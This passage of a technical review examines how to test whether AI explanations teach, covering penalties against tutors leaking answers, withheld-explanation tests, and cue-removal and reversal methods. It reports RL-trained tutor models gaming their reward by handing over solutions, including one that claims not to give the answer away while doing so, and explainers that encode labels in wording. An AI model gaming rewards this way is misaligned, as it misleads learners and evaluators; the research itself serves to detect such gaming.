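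Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained tutors with penalties from 0 to 1.5 and tested them on 500 new problems. A judge from another model family counted the conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution.

| Tutor | Rise in recipient's solve rate (points) | Conversations with a leaked solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
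| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

The first two rows are the most direct evidence that a same-item reward encourages the tutor to give the answer. The tutor started from the same model with the same instructions not to reveal the answer, and training without the penalty tripled its rate of leaks. The recipient's final accuracy is also about what it would get by copying the tutor's answers. The recipient solves roughly a quarter of such problems alone, so a rise of 36.2 points takes it to around 60%, while the untrained tutor model solves 66% by itself.

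Even the smallest penalty, 0.5, cut leaks to 25.1%, below the rate before training, while reducing the recipient's gain by only 5.3 points. At 1.5, just 5.4% of conversations leaked and the gain was still 21.2 points, nearly twice that of the untrained tutor. A scoring model not used in training also rated the teaching much higher at 1.5 than with no penalty (4.4 against −2.8).

Between 0.75 and 1.25, though, raising the penalty didn't consistently reduce leaks. The tutor's leak rate rose from 10.6% to 18.4% when the penalty rose from 0.75 to 1.0, and the recipient did no better. Raising the penalty to 1.25 reduced leaks and improved the recipient's performance. The 7.8-point increase is too large to be explained by the choice of 500 test problems. Variation between training runs is a more likely cause, since the researchers note that simulated conversations can make training unstable and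 they report one result for each penalty.

The leaks at penalties of 1.0 and above also need explaining, because a penalty that large should have made teaching earn more reward than leaking on every problem. The training judge may have missed some leaks. The tutor may not have finished learning, since a run lasted only about 300 updates. The test judge may also have been stricter than the training judge. The published figures don't show which of these mattered most.

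The researchers also tried a stricter rule, under which any conversation the judge rejects earns −λ, however well the recipient does. If the judge is accurate, teaching earns more than giving the answer at any positive penalty. At λ = 1.0, the tutor trained this way leaked in 5.3% of conversations and raised the solve rate by 12.6 points. When the tutor could also plan its replies in text hidden from the recipient, the figures were 6.9% and 20.5 points, about as good as the ordinary rule at λ = 1.5.

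All of these gains are aided, so the 21.2 points may partly reflect help that wouldn't carry over to new problems, as well as leaks that the judge missed. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring learning properly would require a delayed transfer test. A reward measured on new problems would come closer to such a test.

### What the remedies depend on

Both remedies reduced the reward for the shortcut, but they define the shortcut differently. Cetin and colleagues penalize whatever the recipient would not have expected, which requires no judge that the explainer could fool. But a rule that is new to the recipient is also unexpected, so it is penalized just as a leaked answer would be. The penalty may lead the explainer to build up to the new idea in small steps, as a good teacher would, but it may also lead the explainer to avoid ideas that can't be reached that way.

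The tutor's penalty depends on what its judge counts as a leak. The judge's instructions rule out giving the full answer upfront, revealing all the key steps in one message, and walking through the solution without involving the student. A tutor could do one step at a time, ask an easy question after each, and arguably break none of these rules. The researchers found that lightly penalized tutors used questions such as "2+3=?", which leave the recipient almost nothing to do. Here, *handover* means giving the solution, either in words or by leaving only a trivial step.

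Even people can find it hard to spot when a tutor hands over the answer. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present a conversation with the tutor trained at 0.75 as an example of good guidance. In the problem, a student presses the square-root key instead of the square key, gets 9, and has to say what the square key would have given. The tutor says that the original number must be 9² and asks for its value. When the recipient replies 81, the tutor says that 81 is the correct answer, adds that it isn't giving the answer away, and asks for the answer. The recipient says 81 again, and the tutor congratulates it for working this out alone. The correct answer is 6,561, the square of 81. If the researchers could mistake this for good guidance, an automatic judge could too. The judges used in training and testing were different models but followed the same instructions, so the one that counted leaks in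 testing would tend to miss any handover that the instructions don't describe.

Each explainer also learned from a single recipient model, so it could have found wording that works only on that model. Cetin and colleagues have some evidence against this. When they trained a much larger, 32-billion-parameter recipient on explanations from the same small explainer, its average score rose from 53.2 to 73.2, slightly above the 71.5 it reached with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The reward also changed little when they used a similar recipient to compute it. But all these recipients are Qwen2.5 models and may share traits that other models and people lack. The tutor was trained and tested with the same Llama recipient, and no human students took part.

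Researchers could in principle collect the tutor's reward from a class of students, because it requires only the recipient's final answers and a judge. The reward of Cetin and colleagues requires the probability of every token, which researchers can get only from a model.

It is also unclear how heavily to weight the penalty. Cetin and colleagues chose λ = 3 so that the parts of their reward would start out at about the same size. They did not search further because small changes hardly affected how the reward ranked explanations. Their ablation compares a weight of 3 with none, so we don't know whether 1 would have been enough or 10 would have been better. The tutor's results at six penalties are more informative, but they are so irregular that it is hard to recommend any one value.

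Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, use both kinds of penalty. Their explainer writes hints for maths questions that the recipient has just failed eight times in a row. The recipient then makes eight more attempts with the hint in view and learns from them. Since GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt earns the same reward, the basic reward for a hint estimates the chance of a mixed result. If the recipient succeeds on a fraction *p* of its attempts, the reward is

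$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

The explainer gets no reward for a hint that makes the recipient succeed on every attempt. It also gets a fixed penalty of −0.2 for any hint that leaks the final answer or a key intermediate computation.

Even so, an explainer trained this way made the recipient more and more dependent on its hints. Xia and colleagues measure this dependence as *hint reliance*, which for one attempted solution τ to a question *q* with hint *h* is

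$$\rho = \log \pi(\tau \mid q, h) - \log \pi(\tau \mid q)$$

The reliance measure ρ compares how likely the recipient is to write the same solution with and without the hint. It is zero if the hint makes no difference to that likelihood. The researchers average ρ over correct attempts, adjust it for length, and multiply the basic reward by $e^{-\rho/T}$ with *T* = 0.3. An adjusted reliance of 0.3 cuts the reward to 37% of its basic value. Unlike the divergence penalty, this method allows the hint to be unexpected, as long as the recipient could plausibly have written the resulting solution without it.

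The change made hints shorter and more general. In one geometry problem, the unweighted explainer used 108 words to define the coordinates and say which equations to write, and the recipient succeeded in three of eight attempts. The weighted explainer used 18 words to suggest describing the intersection with a parameter and then eliminating it, and the recipient succeeded in one of eight attempts. A ranking by aided accuracy would therefore have placed the longer hint first.

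The researchers then tested recipients without hints on six sets of maths problems. A small Llama recipient scored an average of 21.9 after training without hints, 23.7 after training with unweighted hints and 24.6 with weighted ones. A Qwen recipient scored 41.1, 42.7 and 44.2. Unweighted hints, which supplied much of the solution, still account for more than half of the improvement, so depending on a hint during practice doesn't stop the recipient from learning. Weighting added 0.9 points for Llama and 1.5 for Qwen. The value of *T* also needed tuning, because a stricter setting reduced reliance on hints but left more questions that the recipient failed on every attempt.

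Some answers still leak when both penalties are applied. One problem is to find the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid with parallel sides of 33 and 21 and other sides of 10 and 14. The diagonal is exactly 25, and the weighted explainer's hint, which passed the check for leaked answers, mentions a triangle and "a result just above 25".

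## Tests that take the explanation away

A hint that gives away the diagonal of one trapezoid doesn't help with the next problem. Researchers can therefore test whether an explanation taught anything reusable by removing it and giving the recipient new problems. Pruthi and colleagues automated this test in a paper released in 2020 and published in 2022.

### Training with explanations and testing without them

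In the main experiments, a teacher model classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and an explanation method highlights a tenth of the words in each review. One student model trains with the highlights, and a control student trains without them. Both then predict the teacher's outputs on new reviews without highlights.

*Simulation accuracy* is the probability that student and teacher agree on a new item *x*:

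$$A(S,T) = P\big(f_S(x) = f_T(x)\big)$$

Here $f_T(x)$ is the teacher's output and $f_S(x)$ is the student's prediction of it. The transfer gain is the first student's simulation accuracy minus the control student's.

The student has to learn something from the highlights that it can use without them, and Pruthi and colleagues tried two ways of teaching this. *Attention regularization* works on the student's attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to its representation of the review. Training penalizes the student when these weights stray from the highlighted words, so it learns what kind of word to attend to. In *multitask learning*, the student is trained to predict both the teacher's output and the highlights. The two tasks share most of the student's parameters, so training on one can improve the other.

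The researchers first checked that explanations known to be good would improve the student's accuracy, using reviews in which people had marked the words that justified the verdict. With 600 reviews, attention regularization raised accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5%. The control student needed 1,200 reviews to reach 81.1%, so in this case explaining the reviews helped about as much as doubling their number. Accuracy fell as the researchers randomly removed more of the marked words (a correlation of −0.72).

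### Highlights that only encode the label

The most important check used the position code, which signals the teacher's output by where the highlights fall in the opening words of a review. A student that sees these highlights during the test can predict every output correctly. The table gives simulation accuracy for students that trained on the highlights through attention regularization but did not see them during the test.

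| Highlights during training | BERT-base, 1,000 reviews | BERT-base, 2,000 reviews | BERT-large, 1,000 reviews | BiLSTM with attention, 1,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 92.6 | 92.6 | 78.2 |
| Random words | 90.6 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 78.2 |
| Position code | 82.8 | 88.3 | 90.3 | 68.0 |
| LIME | 91.3 | 92.6 | 92.7 | 79.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6 | 93.6 | 93.4 | 80.8 |
| Teacher's attention | 93.9 | 95.2 | 94.0 | 81.1 |

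(BERT is a family of language models from 2018, and a BiLSTM is an older and weaker kind of network. LIME and integrated gradients are two standard ways of estimating which words affected an output. The last row highlights the words with the highest attention weights in the teacher.)

The position code didn't help any of these students, and it lowered BERT-base's accuracy by 8.7 points with 1,000 reviews. This is probably because attention regularization trained the student to focus on the opening fifth of each review, even when the reviewer's opinion came later. Highlights from the teacher's attention raised the same student's accuracy by 2.4 points.

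The one exception was a BiLSTM without attention, trained by multitask learning on 4,000 reviews, which scored 71.1% with no highlights and 77.4% with the position code. The paper doesn't mark this gain as statistically significant, though it does mark a smaller one in the same column, so the scores may have varied a lot between runs. Random highlights, which carry no information about the label, also raised this student's score to 75.8%. If that gain is real, it may come from the extra task having a steadying effect on a weak student. With 8,000 reviews, the position code was only 0.6 points above the control.

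Pruthi and colleagues conclude that their test resists this kind of cheating. That seems right for the students in the table, but the weak student is the exception. The teacher's attention raised its accuracy to 78.1%, which is 7.0 points higher than with no highlights but only 2.3 points higher than with random ones. The test therefore needs a control with uninformative explanations as well as one with none.

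### Written explanations and language models

These early experiments used small models and highlighted words, but most explanations from current AI systems are written in sentences. *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (Saha, Hase and Bansal, 2023) tested written explanations, with LLaMA-65B as the teacher and the much smaller LLaMA-7B as the student. The student answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar.

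In each of five rounds, the teacher chose two questions, explained them, and added them to the student's prompt as worked examples. The student then answered questions that the teacher had not explained. For comparison, the researchers gave the student examples with no explanations and examples with its own explanations.

| Examples in the student's prompt | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
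|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 55.5 | 56.0 | 59.0 | 57.4 | 57.9 |
| Explained by the student | 56.1 | 55.3 | 54.2 | 53.9 | 53.9 |
| Explained by the teacher | 55.7 | 60.8 | 60.0 | 59.8 | 61.6 |

Saha and colleagues report a 6-point improvement, from 55% to 61.6%. But the student also improved by 2.5 points when it received more examples without explanations. The explanations themselves added 3.6 points, the difference between the two conditions in the last round. The researchers report that the teacher's advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but it ranged from 0.3 to 4.8 points across rounds.

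It is hard to say what the student learned, because the teacher tailored its explanations to the student. In another experiment, tailoring tended to make explanations shorter and more directed at the answer. For example, the teacher was asked whether Planned Parenthood, a reproductive health charity, can tell your university that you have herpes. Without tailoring, it wrote that the charity provides health care and that herpes is a sexually transmitted disease. With tailoring, it added that the charity has no access to your medical records, which nearly settles this question but teaches little about how to answer others.

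Perhaps the student learned to recall relevant facts before answering. But its own explanations had the same form and lowered its score. Those explanations also came with the student's own answers, many presumably wrong, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of poor reasoning from that of wrong labels.

The design is still in use. In *ConSim* (2025), the student is a language model that learns from its prompt. It reads a description of the task, then examples with the outputs of the model being explained and sometimes explanations, which rate the importance of concepts in the text. It then predicts that model's outputs for new examples. *ConSim* withholds the explanations in this last phase because they would leak the label.

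In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) used the same explanations in an aided test and a withheld test. Three language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and a recipient had to predict each model's answer to a second question about the same passage. In the aided test, the recipient was GPT-5-mini, which could see the explanation of the first answer. In the withheld test, it was a small Qwen model that had been trained on the explanations but could no longer see them. The table shows the percentage-point gains in exact matches for two of the three models.

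| Explanation of the first answer | Llama, in view | Llama, withheld | Mistral, in view | Mistral, withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence, quoted | 16.9 | −1.0 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Reasons given after the answer | 3.2 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 15.3 | 18.4 | 3.3 |

The quoted sentence was among the most useful explanations when it was shown, but it did not help once it was withheld. The prompts that Hong and Roth print partly explain this. They give GPT-5-mini both questions and the first answer but not the passage, so a quoted sentence provides text it otherwise lacks. Even a randomly chosen sentence raised GPT-5-mini's score by 4.5 points for Llama. The Qwen student is given the whole passage, so a quoted sentence adds no new information.

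Reasoning written before the answer still improved predictions in both tests that withheld the explanation, though for Mistral it helped less than reasons given after the answer. It may have taught the student more about how to answer such questions than about how a particular model behaves. Llama's reasoning improved GPT-5-mini's predictions of the other two models by an average of 18.2 points, not far below the 24.0 for Llama itself. The test questions came from the same passages as the training questions, so the experiment gives little evidence about how well the improvement would extend to other passages.

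Some research in this tradition keeps the explanations available during testing. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) trained student models to translate into English using maps that link each word of the original to each word of the translation. The researchers computed these maps from the correct translation and gave them to the students at test time too. Each map has a column for every word of the translation, so its width alone reveals the translation's length. The best maps from one teacher raised scores by 20.0 to 28.8 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation.

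Nourbakhsh and colleagues call this an oracle setting and use the scores only to compare methods of making maps. That is reasonable, but the gains don't show that a student would translate better once the map is taken away.

### Gains that depend on the form, the student and the amount of data

An explanation that contains the whole teacher model could earn a perfect score because, as Pruthi and colleagues point out, a student could copy the teacher's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and match every output. They guard against this by allowing only explanations that people can understand, and by using students whose architecture differs from the teacher's. But sending the whole model isn't always cheating. If the expense office had only a dozen rules, a list of all twelve would completely describe its decisions and also be an excellent lesson.

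An explainer that knows the test items could cheat more simply, by giving away their answers. For example, a note on claim 17 could mention that claim 112 is bad, and a reader who remembered it would gain a point without having learned a rule. So the explainer shouldn't see the test items until it has finished writing.

The choice of student also affects the result. Pruthi and colleagues ranked the explanation methods separately for each student and way of learning, and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The average τ was 0.52, so two rankings agreed on the order of about 76% of pairs of methods on average (ignoring ties). When only technical settings such as the learning rate changed, the τ was 0.95.

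Even with an average of 0.52, an individual method can rank very differently from one student to another. With multitask learning, highlights from a method called DeepLIFT tied for last among the ten conditions when the student was BERT-base, but came second when it was BERT-large. The teacher's attention came first with both. A result that holds across several students is much more convincing than a high score with one.

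Tests that show the explanation have the same weakness. When Hong and Roth replaced GPT-5-mini with DeepSeek-R1, the gain from Llama's quoted sentences fell from 16.9 points to 3.9. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained models to explain their own behaviour, then gave the explanations to five other models, which predicted what the trained models would do if the input changed. The explanations were confident and specific but often wrong, so they helped the weaker predictors and hurt the stronger ones.

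*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), which replicates and extends *ConSim*, warns that language models can also bypass the explanations. If a student model can work out the teacher's behaviour from the examples alone, it will score about the same with good explanations, bad ones or none.

Gains usually shrink as the student gets more examples. Pruthi and colleagues also trained students to imitate a question-answering model, using explanations that matched phrases in the question to phrases in the passage. With 250 examples, the explanations added 7.9 points to a score based on word overlap. With 4,000 examples they added 2.9, and with 16,000 the benefit vanished. A student with enough examples can learn the same patterns without explanations, so a smaller gain doesn't mean the explanations became worse. A fair comparison should therefore test several numbers of examples, including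 numbers as small as real recipients will get.

### How many people a test needs

People get far less practice than models do, and it is expensive to test enough of them. In the human test by Pruthi and colleagues, people who had practised with random highlights averaged 75% on their 20 new reviews, compared with 69% for those who had practised with the teacher's attention and 68% for those who had practised with LIME. None of the differences was statistically significant (p-values between 0.14 and 0.87).

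The teacher's attention had produced the best students among the models, so its failure to beat random highlights might suggest that models are poor substitutes for people. Sun relies on the opposite view, citing a positive correlation between automated scores and people's ratings of explanations. The human test was too small to tell us much either way, as the standard formula for sample size shows:

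$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of independent answers needed in each condition, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies. The value 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Telling 60% accuracy from 70% takes 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01, or about 350 answers per condition.

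Twenty answers from one person aren't independent, because someone who is good at the task will tend to get most of them right. If each person gives *m* answers and the correlation between answers from the same person is ρ, the number of answers has to grow by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With 20 answers per person and a correlation of 0.1 (a value chosen for illustration), the factor is 2.9. The test then needs about 1,020 answers, or 52 people, per condition. Giving each person 40 questions instead of 20 would still require 44 people, so recruiting more people is generally better than lengthening the test.

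Pruthi and colleagues had an average of ten people and 200 answers per condition. Under the same assumptions, they could reliably detect only a difference of about 23 points, or 13 if every answer had been independent. Highlights from the teacher's attention raised BERT-base by 2.4 points. Detecting a gain of that size, from 91.5% to 93.9%, would take more than 1,800 independent answers per condition.

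Unlike the automated test, the human test had no group without highlights, so it couldn't show whether highlights of any kind help. The researchers also chose reviews so that the model had misclassified half of them, to stop people from judging the review instead of predicting the model's answer. Someone who judged every review correctly would have matched the model only about half the time. All three groups did better than that, perhaps because they learned some of the patterns in the model's answers or because they misjudged the same difficult reviews as the model.

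Pruthi and colleagues suspect that people struggle to learn a model's behaviour from a few fixed examples, and suggest letting them query the model to test their guesses.

### A protocol for the expense office

To test whether explainer B teaches its readers to compare dates, the company with the expense claims could randomly assign new readers to three groups. All three groups would practise on the same claims in the same order, and readers would decide each claim before seeing the correct verdict.

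| Group | What readers see during practice | What the group controls for |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | The claim, then the verdict | Practice and feedback |
| Filler | The claim with a remark about office procedure, then the verdict | Extra reading and attention |
| Explanation | The claim with B's explanation, then the verdict | – |

The filler should be about as long as B's explanations and contain nothing about how to judge a claim. B's explanations shuffled among the claims wouldn't work as filler, because an explanation attached to the wrong claim still describes the dating rule.

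The company also has to decide whether to give each group the same number of claims or the same amount of time. Using the same number of claims shows whether the explanations add anything beyond the verdicts. But readers with explanations will probably take longer, and the others could have practised on more claims in that time. If the company wants to know how best to use an hour of training, it should give every group the same amount of time.

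In the test, every group judges new claims without explanations or verdicts, since verdicts would let them keep learning. The company should choose these claims without showing them to B. It should also avoid claims so easy that untrained readers get nearly all of them right, because that leaves little room for improvement.

Some of the new claims should test *near transfer*, which is success on a new problem with the same solution structure but different numbers or a different story. A reader who practised on an invoice for a desk might see one for a laptop, again with a purchase date before the approval date. Other claims should test *far transfer*, where the reader has to recognize the principle in an unfamiliar form. For example, an employee might have booked a hotel before a manager agreed to the trip, with no invoice in the file. A reader who rejects the laptop claim but accepts the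 hotel claim has probably learned to compare two dates on a form, but not that the company doesn't pay for anything bought before approval.

The company should score the two kinds separately, and include sound claims with unusual dates to catch readers who now reject too much.

Readers should take one test straight after practice and another, with different claims, a week or more later. They may pass the immediate test with a rule they soon forget, and experiments on how AI help affects people often include no later test. A delayed test is less informative for a model. If its practice examples are in its prompt, it can use them only while they stay there, however much time passes.

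The analysis should compare readers rather than individual answers, and the number of readers needed depends on the gain the company wants to detect. With 20 claims per test and the same correlation of 0.1, the company needs 52 readers per group to detect a rise from 60% to 70%, but only 12 to detect B's rise from 60% to 80%. If it can't recruit enough readers to detect the smaller gain, it should report the range of gains consistent with its data instead of concluding that readers learned nothing from the explanations.

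The company can measure the aided gain on another set of claims with B's explanations visible. To find out how much of that gain comes from leaked verdicts, it needs a different test that also keeps the explanation visible.

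## Tests that keep the explanation but remove its hint

When explanations are withheld, explainer A's readers score 60 on new expense claims and explainer C's score 62, so that test can't distinguish a telltale phrase from a real fact about a claim. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to keep the explanation visible and find out which part the reader uses. The experimenter can hide the claim, reword the explanation, attach it to another claim, cut it short, or have a judge inspect it.

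### Guessing the answer from the explanation alone

In the simplest test, the recipient sees the explanation without the question and tries to name the label. If it succeeds more often than it would by always picking the most common label, the explanation must carry some information about the label.

Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) ran an early version of this kind of test in *e-SNLI*. Each item in their dataset is a pair of sentences, labeled by whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Crowdworkers who knew the label wrote the explanations. In one pair, the first sentence has an adult holding a stick and the second has an adult walking away empty-handed, and the worker explained that holding a stick means using your hands. A neural network that read only the explanations chose the right label for 96.83% of the test items. A similar network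 that read only the sentence pairs got 84.01%, so the explanations predicted the labels better than the sentence pairs did.

The way the researchers collected the explanations probably contributed to this. Workers used stock phrases, such as "Just because … doesn't mean …" for neutral pairs, and the researchers had 11% of the explanations rewritten because they were too close to such templates. Workers also had to highlight important words and reuse at least half of them in the explanation, but for neutral pairs they could highlight words only in the second sentence. The choice of words may therefore have hinted at the label even without a stock phrase.

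Text can also reveal a label that nobody meant it to convey. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) concerns features that researchers extract from a model's internal activity. Some are stable, meaning that they reappear when the extraction is repeated from a different random start. After reading labelled examples of both kinds, GPT-5 had to predict which features were stable from short machine-written descriptions alone. The researchers concluded that the descriptions strongly reflected stability. They also gave GPT-5 a sample from each class, without mentioning stability, and had it summarize the typical patterns. The expense company could use the same method to find cues by sorting A's notes into two unlabelled piles and having a model describe the difference.

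Searching for label words takes less work but is a much weaker test. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports a search for words such as "addiction" or "addicted" in explanations whose label was addiction. It found them in 5.6% of the explanations in test data annotated by experts and 8% in data annotated by novices. This kind of search finds stated verdicts but misses almost all other leaks. For example, A's notes contain neither "sound" nor "bad", so the search would give them a leakage rate of zero.

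A good argument makes its conclusion predictable, even to someone who sees only the explanation. Anyone who reads C's note that an invoice duplicates another will guess that the claim is bad, as will anyone who reads B's note that the purchase came before the approval. All three explainers would therefore fail a rule against predictable labels. A high score at guessing from the explanation alone shows that the explanation contains the label, but not whether the reader gets it from a reason or from a habit of wording.

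Whether an explanation counts as leaking depends on who tries to guess the answer from it. Hase and colleagues used T5, a small language model, to classify explanations as leaking or non-leaking, then tried to guess the answers themselves for 600 explanations. They guessed correctly for 87 (41%) of the 214 that the model classed as non-leaking. Some of those were presumably lucky, since random guessing among the three options would be right a third of the time. But the researchers failed to guess the answer for only 45 explanations that the model classed as leaking, so the model probably missed many real leaks.

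### Neutral wording

A second approach rewrites the explanation so that its wording no longer varies with the label. The company could replace both "clearly in order" and "appears in order" with "reviewed" and leave everything else alone. A's reader then drops from 95 to 60, while B's stays at 85 and C's at 90. The loss measures how much the cue contributed:

$$\text{cue gain} = \text{Acc}(\text{original wording}) - \text{Acc}(\text{neutral wording})$$

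This also settles the case where B adopts A's phrases. The reader scores 96 with the phrases and 85 without them, so the phrases account for all 11 extra points.

The test detects only cues the recipient already uses. Someone on their first day doesn't know what A's "appears" signals and would do equally badly with either wording, so the company should use readers who have had time to learn A's habits. It should also tell them that it has standardized the wording. Otherwise they might take "reviewed" as approval, accept every claim, and end up below 60.

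Deciding what to remove is harder, because the leak and the reasoning are usually mixed together. If the company removed every word that predicts a verdict, it would delete "duplicates" from C's notes, because duplicate invoices are always bad. The score of C's reader would then fall to 60, and C would look just like A. A workable rule is to keep whatever the reader can check against the file, such as a duplicate invoice or a date, and remove what the reader has to take on trust.

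Rewriting can also damage an explanation in ways unrelated to cues, for instance by breaking a sentence that later ones depend on. The company can control for this with a third version, rewritten just as heavily but with the verdict left in. Suppose readers score 90 with the original, 84 with this control and 80 with the neutral version. Then 6 points of the drop came from rewriting and only 4 from removing the cue. The company can then check for remaining cues by repeating the explanation-only test on the neutral notes. A's notes should no longer help guessers, and if guessers still do well, the notes contain another cue.

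One could instead ask the explainer to leave out the hints. In *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*, Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025) told four language models not to reveal or hint at the label, then trained small classifiers with the explanations. On 840 items from e-SNLI, explanations from GPT-4o mini raised accuracy by 19.4 points on average. Explanations written by people, who had no such instruction, raised it by 29.0.

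Hints in the human explanations may account for the 9.6-point difference, but people may also have explained these sentences better. On a set of health claims, the models' explanations helped more than the human ones. Hints may also have contributed to the 19.4 points, because models don't reliably follow instructions to leave them out. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues instructed an untrained maths tutor model never to reveal the answer, but it did so in 29.3% of conversations.

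### Reversing the cue

The experimenter can also make a cue point to the wrong answer and leave the reasoning unchanged. The company would swap A's two phrases, writing "clearly in order" on claims that A thinks are bad. A reader who follows the phrases would drop from 95 to 5.

With two possible labels, reversal gives an estimate of how often readers rely on the cue. Suppose the original cue is right on a share *q* of items. The reader follows it on a share *w* of them and gets the rest right at a rate *a*:

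$$\text{Acc}_{\text{original}} = wq + (1-w)a$$

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{reversed}} = w(1-q) + (1-w)a$$

Subtracting the second from the first removes *a*:

$$w = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{original}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{reversed}}}{2q-1}$$

For A, *q* is 0.95 and the accuracy falls by 0.90, so *w* is 1 and the reader decides every claim by the phrase. If another reader fell only from 90 to 72, *w* would be 0.18 ÷ 0.90, or 20%. (This assumes that the cue is equally reliable on the items where the reader follows it and where the reader doesn't.)

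Reversal keeps the length and grammar of the explanation, so it does less damage than deletion. But a reversed verdict contradicts the reasoning beside it, and a reader who notices may stop trusting the phrase. The estimate of *w* will then be too low. When the readers are people, reversal also deliberately misleads them, so the experimenter has to tell them afterwards.

Jiang and colleagues automated a version of this for written explanations. They first train a deliberately small model to predict the label from the explanation alone, and find the words it relies on most across the dataset. They chose a small model because it should pick up shortcuts without being able to follow the reasoning. A second model then rewrites those words once for each possible label, so that every explanation exists in a version that leans towards "true" and another that leans towards "false". Finally, they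 train an evaluating model on all the versions together, with a penalty that discourages it from using anything that differs between them. The score is how much the explanation *r* raises the log-probability of the right label *y*, compared with a model that sees only the question *x*:

$$S = \text{avg}\{\log p(y \mid x, r) - \log p(y \mid x)\}$$

When two answers are equally likely, knowing the right one for certain is worth log 2, or about 0.69. The table gives scores on yes-or-no questions like the one about Chuck Norris and the horse.

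| Explanation | Score without the correction | Score with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts, from human annotators | 0.121 | 0.115 |
| The same facts plus the answer | 0.673 | 0.119 |
| The answer alone | 0.673 | 0.038 |
| Question and answer merged into one statement | 0.505 | 0.043 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 0.501 | 0.283 |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 0.412 | 0.253 |
| Written by Llama2-7B | 0.155 | 0.100 |
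| Written by Flan-T5 Large | 0.102 | 0.061 |

The first four rows are the best evidence for the method, because the researchers planted the leaks and knew what the result should be. Adding the answer to the facts raises the uncorrected score more than fivefold but barely changes the corrected one.

The GPT-4 row is harder to interpret. Correction removes 44% of the score. Almost half of the explanations' apparent value could have come from cues, or the method could have removed some of the reasoning too, since the researchers set it to remove words very aggressively. The human-written facts lost only 5%, but they were bare lists without a conclusion, so there was little to remove. Both the corrected and uncorrected scores put the four models in the same order as people's ratings, so the agreement that Jiang and colleagues point out is no evidence for the correction.

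A small detecting model can also miss cues. The one here relies mostly on which words appear, not their positions, so it would probably miss a code like the one Pruthi and colleagues built from the position of highlighted words.

### Borrowing another item's explanation

An explanation that teaches a rule should also help with another item that the same rule covers. The experimenter can test this by swapping the explanations of two such items that have opposite labels.

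Camburu and colleagues did not run this test, but one of their examples includes an explanation that would pass it. "A woman is a person" explains why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park". It explains equally well why the same sentence contradicts "There is no person in the park". Because the explanation alone doesn't reveal the label, a reader has to work out what follows from it for either pair. Another possible explanation for the second pair is that there cannot be no person in the park if a woman is there. That wording makes the label easy to guess, and attaching it to the first pair would mislead a careless reader.

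In the expense office, suppose each reader gets a note from a claim with the opposite verdict. In theory, this test distinguishes A, B and C. B's reader would still learn to compare dates and might score around 80, as on new claims. A's reader would follow the wrong phrase and score about 5. C's reader would look for a duplicate invoice, find none, and fall back to roughly 60.

In practice, the reader may dismiss B's note as a mistake because it mentions dates that don't match the file. The company could avoid this by saying that the note belongs to another claim, but then A's reader would ignore the phrase and score 60, like C's. The swap would then single out B but not distinguish A from C, just as withholding the explanation does. The test also requires someone to know which rule governs each item, which is easy with approval dates but much harder with commonsense questions, where two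 items rarely share a rule.

### Showing only the first part

Researchers can find out which parts of a long explanation help by cutting it off at different points. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) applies this method to reasoning traces, the working that some models write out before they answer. The researchers collected about 84,000 traces from 12 models on competition maths, graduate-level science and law-school logic questions. Two much smaller models then continued from the first part of a trace and gave an answer. The researchers used only traces that reached the right answer, on problems that all 12 models had solved.

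Plotting the small models' accuracy against the share of the trace they saw gives a *truncation curve*. The researchers summarize it with two numbers. First-order transfer utility is the average height of the curve. (Despite the name, it is a form of aided accuracy, because the recipient works on the same problem that the trace solves.) Second-order transfer utility measures how evenly the successes are spread. If *h*(*x*) is the share of traces with which the recipient first succeeds at cut-off point *x*, and there are *n* cut-off points, it is

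$$\frac{-\sum_x h(x)\log h(x)}{\log n}$$

This is 0 when every first success comes at the same point and 1 when they are spread evenly. The invented traces below show why both numbers are useful. In them, the recipient can solve 20% of the problems alone, and it keeps getting a problem right once it has solved it.

| Kind of trace | First 20% shown | 40% | 60% | 80% | All | Average height | Evenness |
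|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the answer at once | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| States the answer only at the end | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 100 | 36 | 0.31 |
| Works towards the answer in steps | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 60 | 1 |

A trace that gives the answer away immediately scores well on average height. It scores poorly on evenness, but so would a trace in which a single good idea solves the problem. A sudden jump in the curve therefore shows where to look, but someone still has to read the sentence that caused it. This would be quick for A's notes, because the curve would stay at 60 until the last sentence and then jump to 95.

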